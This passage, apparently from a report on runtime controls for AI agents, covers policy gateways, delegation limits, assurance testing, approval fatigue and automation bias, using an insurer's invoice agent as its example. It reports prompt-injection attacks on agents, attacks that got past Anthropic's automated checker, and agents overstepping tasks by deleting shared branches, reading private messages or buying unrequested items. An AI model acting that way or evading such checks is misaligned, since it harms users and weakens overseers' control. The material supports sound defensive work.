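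The insurer has to choose whether to total payments by invoice or by supplier. Totaling by invoice doesn't affect a supplier's other bills, but it relies on the agent recording the invoice number correctly. Totaling by supplier over a week avoids this problem, but it would delay payments to an honest caterer who sends three bills for $8,000.

The insurer also has to choose where to keep the sum. The log of a single run contains only that run's payments. If three copies of the agent share the work, or if the agent starts a new run each morning, the sum must come from the payment system that every run uses.

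Some rules concern the order of actions instead of a sum. For example, the insurer could refuse any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 48 hours, which would give staff time to phone the supplier. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes other work that supports rules that depend on earlier events. The draft Agent Action Decision Protocol decides on each action using current budgets, reserved amounts and approvals. FORGE applies policies written in Datalog, a language for logical rules, while the agent runs.

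### Two ways to write the rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for agents in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Before any transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. The payment to the son goes through, but a payment to a new colleague also called Bob waits for the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan.

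A rule in *AgentSpec* triggers only when all its conditions are met. If the insurer put "account not in register" and "amount above $20,000" in one rule, the rule would catch only payments that broke both limits, so each limit needs its own rule. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead.

Unlike *AgentSpec*, *Progent* blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and the values it may receive. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. When the gateway blocks a call, it returns an error so the agent can continue with the rest of its task. This default is safer for payments than *AgentSpec*'s, because a forgotten rule delays a payment instead of letting a wrong one through.

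The drawback is that someone has to permit everything the agent needs. *Progent* uses a language model for much of this work. The model drafts a policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Because the model might make mistakes or follow a planted instruction, a solver (software that settles logical questions exactly) compares each revision with the previous policy. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

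The insurer wouldn't want a model to redraft its payment limits. *Progent* also has fixed policies that take priority over those a model drafts, so the firm's bans hold even when a task seems to require breaking them.

### How well do they work?

Wang and colleagues tested *AgentSpec* on a coding agent, a household robot agent and a self-driving system. Shi and colleagues tested *Progent* on AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios.

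| Test | Harm | Useful work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec*, 750 risky coding requests | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run | About 3 milliseconds per check |
| *AgentSpec*, robot | Dangerous tasks carried out fell from as many as 79% in one category to 0% in all ten | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |
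| *Progent*, AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | Extra model calls to draft and revise the policy |
| *Progent*, ASB | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same | As above |

Wang and colleagues put the success rate for code at over 90%, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The difference seems to come from two categories, with 58 programs in total, in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. About one flag in six was a false alarm, so the delay in practice would depend much more on how fast people respond than on the software.

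The robot's perfect score is probably a best case, because the researchers could see descriptions of the dangers when they wrote the rules. The rules also made the robot fail about 7% of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. In the driving tests, the hand-written rules prevented all eight violations, while rules drafted by OpenAI's o1, an old model, prevented five.

*Progent*'s results assume a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. When a careful reviewer checked the initial policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, though that reviewer was also idealised. Both AgentDojo rates come from GPT-4o, which is long out of date. With Claude Sonnet 4, a somewhat newer model, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without *Progent* and 0.5% with it. A gateway is therefore still useful when the model is more resistant to attack, but there are fewer attacks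 left to stop.

### Where did the account number come from?

A gateway can also track where each piece of data came from. When the invoice agent reads an email, the gateway labels everything in it "untrusted". If the agent copies an account number from the email into a payment, the label goes with it, and a rule can block any payment whose account number isn't from the register. Labels can also keep anything marked "medical" out of emails to other companies.

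Shi and colleagues describe two such systems. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request, so that text the agent reads later can't alter them. It requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent somewhat less useful. FIDES labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and tracks those labels as the agent works, but someone has to label the data sources first.

Strict labels would stop every payment at the insurer, because the invoice amount also arrives by email and would be labeled untrusted. The insurer would need a way to mark a value as trusted after checking it, for example against the purchase order. For account numbers, the list of registered payees provides much the same protection with less effort. Labels are more useful when the insurer can't list the acceptable values in advance, as with the text of a letter.

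### Authority that shrinks

Suppose the clerk approves a $15,000 payment at noon, scheduled to go out at 4 p.m. At 2 p.m. the vendor replaces the agent's model, so the insurer's test results no longer apply. Should the payment still go out?

Shajari's proposal of November 2026 would stop it. The proposal ties an agent's authority to the evidence for trusting it, and it asks two separate questions about each piece of evidence. In symbols, evidence e counts at time t only if:

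Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result can be valid, in that nobody has found an error in it, and still not apply to the current state. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become volatile, the results are still valid, but for different conditions. The agent could then go from trading on its own to taking smaller positions, making only trades that a person approves, or only giving recommendations. New evidence can restore its authority, up to a limit its owner has set.

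Each change in authority gets a new version number. In the example, the system authorises an order under version 41 and queues it. The agent's trading limit then falls, which creates version 42. A gateway just before the broker detects the old number and rejects the order, which needs a new authorisation. A check made only when the agent first requested the trade would have missed the lower limit. A second version number can track changes in facts that affect a single action, such as a cancelled purchase order, when the agent's general authority hasn't changed.

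Shajari built a prototype for trading and tested it in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, left it alone when a change didn't matter, and rejected outdated orders. These were pass-or-fail tests of one program by its designer, so they don't measure how often it would prevent harm. The method also works only if someone or something detects that conditions have changed. If the triggers are too sensitive, the agent may lose its authority whenever markets get busy, which is when staff have the least time to take over.

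### Limits on delegation

An agent that hands work to another agent shouldn't be able to hand over more authority than it has. If P is what the first agent may do and T is what the subtask requires, the second agent should get at most:

P ∩ T

This is the set of actions that appear in both. If an invoice agent asks a helper to read a scanned bill, it should let the helper open that file but not make payments.

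Limits on amounts need another rule when an agent delegates work. Suppose the invoice agent has a daily limit of $100,000 and gives three helpers the same limit. Each helper stays within the original agent's authority, but together they could pay out $300,000 a day. The insurer can divide the limit among the helpers or have them all draw on one shared total. A shared total leaves less of the limit unused, but one busy helper could use it all.

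The gateway also has to identify which agent issued each call. According to Shajari, the CapScope system uses trusted input to set a ceiling for the whole task, gives each agent its own permissions outside the model's text, and checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

*Progent* can apply one policy to a whole group of agents or a separate policy to each. Shi and colleagues tested a shared policy on a coordinator and six specialists, including a banking agent and a travel agent, and blocked more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A shared policy made sense there because all seven agents worked for the same user. It would be less suitable for the company that splits its payments among a reader, a preparer and a submitter, because the reader could then do anything the submitter can.

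When an agent loses its authority, any authority it delegated should also end. If the insurer suspends the invoice agent, every permission that agent gave to helpers should lapse immediately, including permissions for queued calls.

### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that sets out such a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four components. One matches each proposed action to a registered agent. A controls repository holds the rules, which can come from law, company policy, product terms or the customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" applies the rules, and a tamper-evident log records every decision.

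The engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it, which means letting it go ahead but flagging it for monitoring. The insurer could escalate the law firm's $24,000 invoice instead of refusing it, because the bill may be genuine. Observation suits internal notes better than payments, since someone may not see a flag on a payment until the money has gone.

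Each proposal comes with a "governance envelope", a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Since the agent's stated reasons may be wrong, the rules should depend on facts from other systems wherever possible.

Firms can adopt the framework in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. An agent can produce the envelope itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the calls of an existing agent. A gateway is easier to add to a product the firm didn't build, but the calls it intercepts may contain little about the agent's reasons.

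The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports tests in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice. This range suggests that the design is practical, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions the design stops. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

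Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has argued for such limits by asking why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Shajari's paper gives a reason to make the agent's boundaries tighter than the manager's, since software doesn't have the professional duty and career concerns that restrain employees.

A firm with many agents may want to reuse its assessment of each type of action. Hsu and colleagues cite a proposal by Szpruch and colleagues for reusable catalogues of agents' capabilities. A bank could do a single assessment of the ability to release a payment, and the owners of many deployments could use the results. Hsu and colleagues accept that this would save money, but they still want a profile for each combination of capabilities, because capabilities can interact in ways that separate assessments miss.

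### What rules can't settle

A gateway can apply every rule correctly and still allow a harmful payment if the register contains the wrong account. *Progent*'s tests largely leave out this kind of problem. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks in which misleading information steers a travel agent towards a different, genuine hotel. They reason that someone who controls the information doesn't need a hidden instruction, and that even a person couldn't tell the difference. This is a fair way to test *Progent*, but the 1.0% rate therefore doesn't cover harm from false facts. The insurer's staff need to verify the register, and the gateway should hold a payment if it can't read the register.

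Duties that depend on judgement are also hard to enforce. When Wang and colleagues had o1 draft a rule from the instruction not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, the rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A more precise instruction would have fixed that rule, but "recommend only suitable funds" is harder to make precise. Shajari concedes that writing a requirement into a profile doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet it if software can't reliably observe or enforce it, and that this applies to many social and ethical requirements. Software can still hold a recommendation until the necessary facts are on file, and then pass the decision to an adviser.

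Refusing an action can also be dangerous. One driving rule that o1 wrote made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which could cause a rear-end collision. The hand-written rule instead set distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

Similar problems would arise at the power station if the gateway lost contact with the boiler's pressure sensor. A gateway that failed closed would refuse every command, including one to lower the pressure. A better rule would let the agent lower the pressure target within its approved range, but not raise it, while the reading is missing. An alarm would also call an operator, because lower pressure means less electricity.

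When a safety check is unavailable, neither blocking nor allowing every order is always safe in a hospital. If the allergy database goes down, the gateway can't confirm that an antibiotic is safe for a patient, but a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) can die without one. The policy should therefore name the person who receives each held order and set a deadline for a decision. The deadline for a sepsis order might be five minutes, with a phone call to the doctor on duty, while an order for acne cream can wait until the database is back.

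## How can a profile be tested, and when does it lapse?

An organisation can test a profile by running the agent on set tasks and checking that its controls work, including human approval of its actions. The results describe the agent as it was on the day of the test. A profile therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner.

### Who did the checking?

Hsu and colleagues sort the evidence behind a profile into three assurance levels. These levels, unlike safety integrity levels, rank how thoroughly someone has checked the profile and how independent that person is.

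| | What happens | What the firm may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, asserted | Software compiles the profile from documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent. | What it believes it has deployed |
| Level 2, validated | The firm tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions tested |
| Level 3, verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the same tests and signs a report | The same, on someone else's word |
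| Benchmark flag (separate) | An outside assessor runs the agent in a shared environment, on hidden tasks that change over time | A result that others can compare with their own |

Even Level 1 can expose problems, such as the insurer's invoice agent having credentials that let it edit bank details when a written rule forbids it. At Level 2, the insurer would tell the agent to change a test supplier's bank details and see whether anything stops it.

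The benchmark flag doesn't raise a profile's level. A benchmark gives every firm's agent the same invented suppliers and payment system, so a buyer can compare two agents but can't tell how either would behave with the insurer's own software. Hsu and colleagues think benchmarks could help small banks that can't afford their own tests, but say researchers still have to work out which parts of a deployment a benchmark should include.

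Assurance can differ across the four parts of a profile's claim: the autonomy tier (T), the domain (O), the actions (A) and the controls (C). The lowest of the four sets the headline level:

headline level = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside assessor has verified the invoice agent's permissions and payment limits, and the insurer has done its own tests of the domain, but nobody has tested whether the clerk reads what she approves. The headline is Level 1. Without this rule, the insurer could advertise an "independently verified" agent whose main safeguard was untested. An outside assessor couldn't test that safeguard with laboratory tests alone, because the evidence is in the insurer's approval logs.

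### A good average with one disaster

Suppose two agents each process 300 test invoices. The first handles 294 correctly but holds back six valid ones. The second handles 299 correctly but pays one to a fraudster. The second has the better average, 99.7% against 98%, but it fails the floor against paying unverified accounts. Under the draft, failing a floor blocks the profile whatever the average. As with severity ratings, the insurer should set its floors before it sees any results.

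In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. They report it separately:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Because the score is still an average, an agent that commits a high-level violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-level violation in 4%. The insurer would still need a floor to tell them apart.

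### Does it work the same way twice?

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, through similar steps and at a similar cost. Robustness covers whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request. Predictability covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how badly.

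They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

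If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the formula measures how consistent the results are, not how good they are. Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones. If the invoice agent always fails on handwritten invoices, the insurer can send those to a clerk, but it can't do that if the agent fails on one invoice in ten at random.

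Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is a poor sign for an agent that pays invoices.

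Recent models' average confidence is closer to their real success rate than earlier models' was, but on GAIA their confidence ratings are not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An insurer that had the clerk check only the payments the agent rated as uncertain could therefore miss many of the bad ones.

These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and an AI judge decided what counted as a violation. The researchers also set the models' randomness as low as they could, so agents in ordinary use may vary more. The scores will date quickly as new models appear, but the method will stay useful for longer. Hsu and colleagues adopt most of its measures and report them separately instead of as one score.

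### What 300 clean runs can prove

The insurer's profile reports no floor failures in 300 test cases. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of getting 300 clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. That could be good enough for an office that handles a few dozen invoices a day. For a bank whose agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the bank would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out more than one failure a day.

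Hsu and colleagues also want tests to cover many kinds of situation, including requests outside the agent's domain, outdated data, hidden instructions and slow human replies. If the insurer divides its 300 cases evenly among ten kinds, each gets 30. Even if the agent passes all 30 cases of one kind, its failure rate on that kind could be almost 10%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the test cases resemble the real work, that nothing changes afterwards and that the tester notices every failure. A test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how much the first assumption matters. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the added safeguards. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate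 would be about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario will often end the same way. If they always did, the test would have only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

An attacker breaks the second assumption. Suppose one unusual invoice layout in 1,000 makes the agent misread the amount. Honest suppliers will rarely use that layout, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it every time. The insurer therefore needs testers who search for failures, as well as a sample of ordinary invoices. Even these testers can understate the risk. Trajectory Labs' attacks were developed on an older Claude model, so someone who practised on the current ones might do better.

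Ordinary change has a similar effect. If the insurer buys a rival and inherits 400 suppliers whose invoices look different, its 300 old cases no longer represent the agent's work. The 1% limit then stops applying, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### People who approve too easily

Many profiles rely on a person to approve the agent's actions, so the organisation also has to test how well that person reviews them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users before it ran a command, and Anthropic reports that they approved 97% of the requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users checked the requests, because most of the commands were probably safe.

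Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

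Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that checker. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the rate in real use may be higher than 13.6%. The decline is consistent with people approving by habit, but the testers who got through the most requests may also have been the least careful. Anthropic doesn't present the checker as a full replacement for human review, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

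Evidence from real work points the same way, though less dramatically. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

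The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues grew longer. A manager who looked only at that figure might have thought the reviewers were taking more care.

People outside software firms also approve many agent actions that exceed the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40%, mainly because they usually chose the rule "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Both groups reported feeling in control. Some participants may have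 wanted the extras, so their approvals were not necessarily careless.

Approval requests can themselves contribute to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of the reports, approval was automatic, often because users had tired of answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever it contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust, and suggests that each request show whether the user could recover from a mistake.

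### Doctors and wrong advice

Training and expertise do not reliably protect people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot.

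The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists in which the effect was larger. The radiologists saw simulated suggestions, presented as an AI system's, for how to categorize mammograms. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

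People who agree with an AI's wrong suggestion are not always over-relying on it, because some cases would have misled them anyway. Any test with planted errors therefore needs a comparison with people who didn't see the suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. Their three best guesses included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of cases with AI help and 62.3% without it. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it, a difference that could be due to chance.

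Live care also provides some reassuring evidence. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, analysts could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors evidently weren't copying its output wholesale. The comparison doesn't show how they would have reacted to a dangerous mistake by the chatbot.

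Screen design can help reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, again with planted errors. Half saw a reminder of the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

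### Testing the accounts clerk

The insurer could look at four measures of its clerk's approvals, none of which is enough alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most payments take her two seconds | A long time may mean that the payment sat in a queue |
| Edits | She never corrects a payment | The screen may make corrections difficult |
| Rejections | She never refuses one | A very accurate agent gives her little to refuse |
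| Planted errors | Most get through | Obvious errors make her look more careful than she is |

Planted errors are the most informative because the insurer knows the right answer. Suppose it inserts 20 wrong payments over two months, such as bills for goods that never arrived. The gateway blocks each one even if the clerk approves it. If she catches six, her true catch rate is probably between 12% and 54%. Even 54% is poor for someone who is meant to check every payment.

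The insurer would then have to reclassify the agent from T2 to T3. That would mean testing other things, such as how quickly a person responds when the agent asks for help, how long they need to take over competently, and what the agent does in the meantime.

Staff may reasonably dislike being tested in secret, and a manager could use the results to punish a clerk who has too many payments to read. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections. They also admit that nobody yet knows which catch rate should separate T2 from T3, or whether people who catch planted errors also catch real ones.

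If the clerk does badly, adding more approval requests will probably make things worse. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This difference suggests asking less often, about decisions that matter, although plans may also deserve more criticism. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

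### Which changes end a profile?

Each of the two sample profiles in the draft lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that call for some retesting and changes that don't matter. Their approach, with a few additions, might give this list for the invoice agent.

| Change | Effect | What the insurer does |
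|---|---|---|
| New model, or a harness change that could alter behaviour | Void | Repeats the full test |
| New tool for emailing suppliers | Void | Tests the tool alone and in combination with the others |
| Wider credentials or loss of a payment limit | Void | Restores the limit or retests without it |
| Invoices from abroad | Void if the agent is to handle them | Adds foreign invoices to the test |
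| New owner | Void until the new owner signs | Reviews the profile; earlier test results can stand |
| New accounts clerk | Partial retest | Plants errors again |
| New colours on a report | None | Records the change |

A change of owner matters because the owner vouches for facts that no test covers and decides when to stop the agent. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, warnings may go unread.

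Partial retests can miss new faults. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's automated checker. Anthropic strengthened the checker, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened checker caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one would have caught. Apollo would not have found these new misses if it had repeated only the attacks that first succeeded.

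Some agents rewrite their own instructions, skills or memory as they work, so an agent can come to differ from the version that was tested even without a vendor update. Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't automatically keep its earlier authority after such learning. The insurer could freeze the agent's memory to avoid the problem, or save each change as a new version and test it before use.

Other changes show up only in monitoring. If the share of invoices the agent holds back drops from its usual 4% to 1%, something has changed, even if nobody has complained. Suppliers may be sending cleaner invoices, or the agent may have stopped noticing mismatches. The insurer could suspend automatic payments until it finds out which. A rise in blocked tool calls deserves the same attention, because it shows that the agent is attempting more forbidden actions, even though the gateway is blocking them.

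After an incident, the insurer should first compare what happened with the profile. If the agent exceeded its permitted limits, the profile's claim was false and the profile is void. If the agent stayed within them and still did harm, the limits or the tests were too weak. In both cases, the incident should become a new test case, and the owners of similar agents should hear about it.

Anthropic has used real incidents to test its safeguards. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases such as an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction. Anthropic also built a test set from 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the company's automated checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%, but the test uses mistakes that a real agent made.

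### The price of fresh evidence

Repeated testing takes a lot of staff time. If the insurer runs its 300 cases five times each and a person spends two minutes checking each result, one test takes 50 hours. Monthly tests would take 600 hours a year for a single agent. Software can grade most of the runs, but someone then has to check the software and the answer key, as the errors in τ-bench show.

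Hsu and colleagues would save money by giving every agent a cheap Level 1 profile and reserving outside assessment for shared platforms and riskier agents. They don't yet have cost figures, but they plan to measure the effort in real firms. They say the project should stop if even Level 1 profiles prove expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

An outside assessor has less reason than the insurer to hide a bad result, but still has some, since the insurer may choose and pay the assessor. The draft leaves rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications for later. It also has the assessor run the same kind of tests as the firm, so both could miss the same danger. Assessors should be free to add their own cases. They should also agree with the firm, before testing starts, that they will publish the result whatever it is.

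Model updates are the hardest problem, because evidence can go out of date before it is published. The Trajectory Labs evaluation also covered an OpenAI product, in the version available on 17 July. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it added a footnote saying that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, and that this could change the results.

The insurer can ask its vendor for a fixed model version and test the next one alongside it, using copies of real invoices and giving the new version no ability to make payments. This works until the vendor retires the old version, or until an update fixes a security flaw that can't wait for a full test. The insurer could then install the update at once but remove the agent's payment tool. The agent could still match invoices, and the clerk would enter the payments until the tests were finished.
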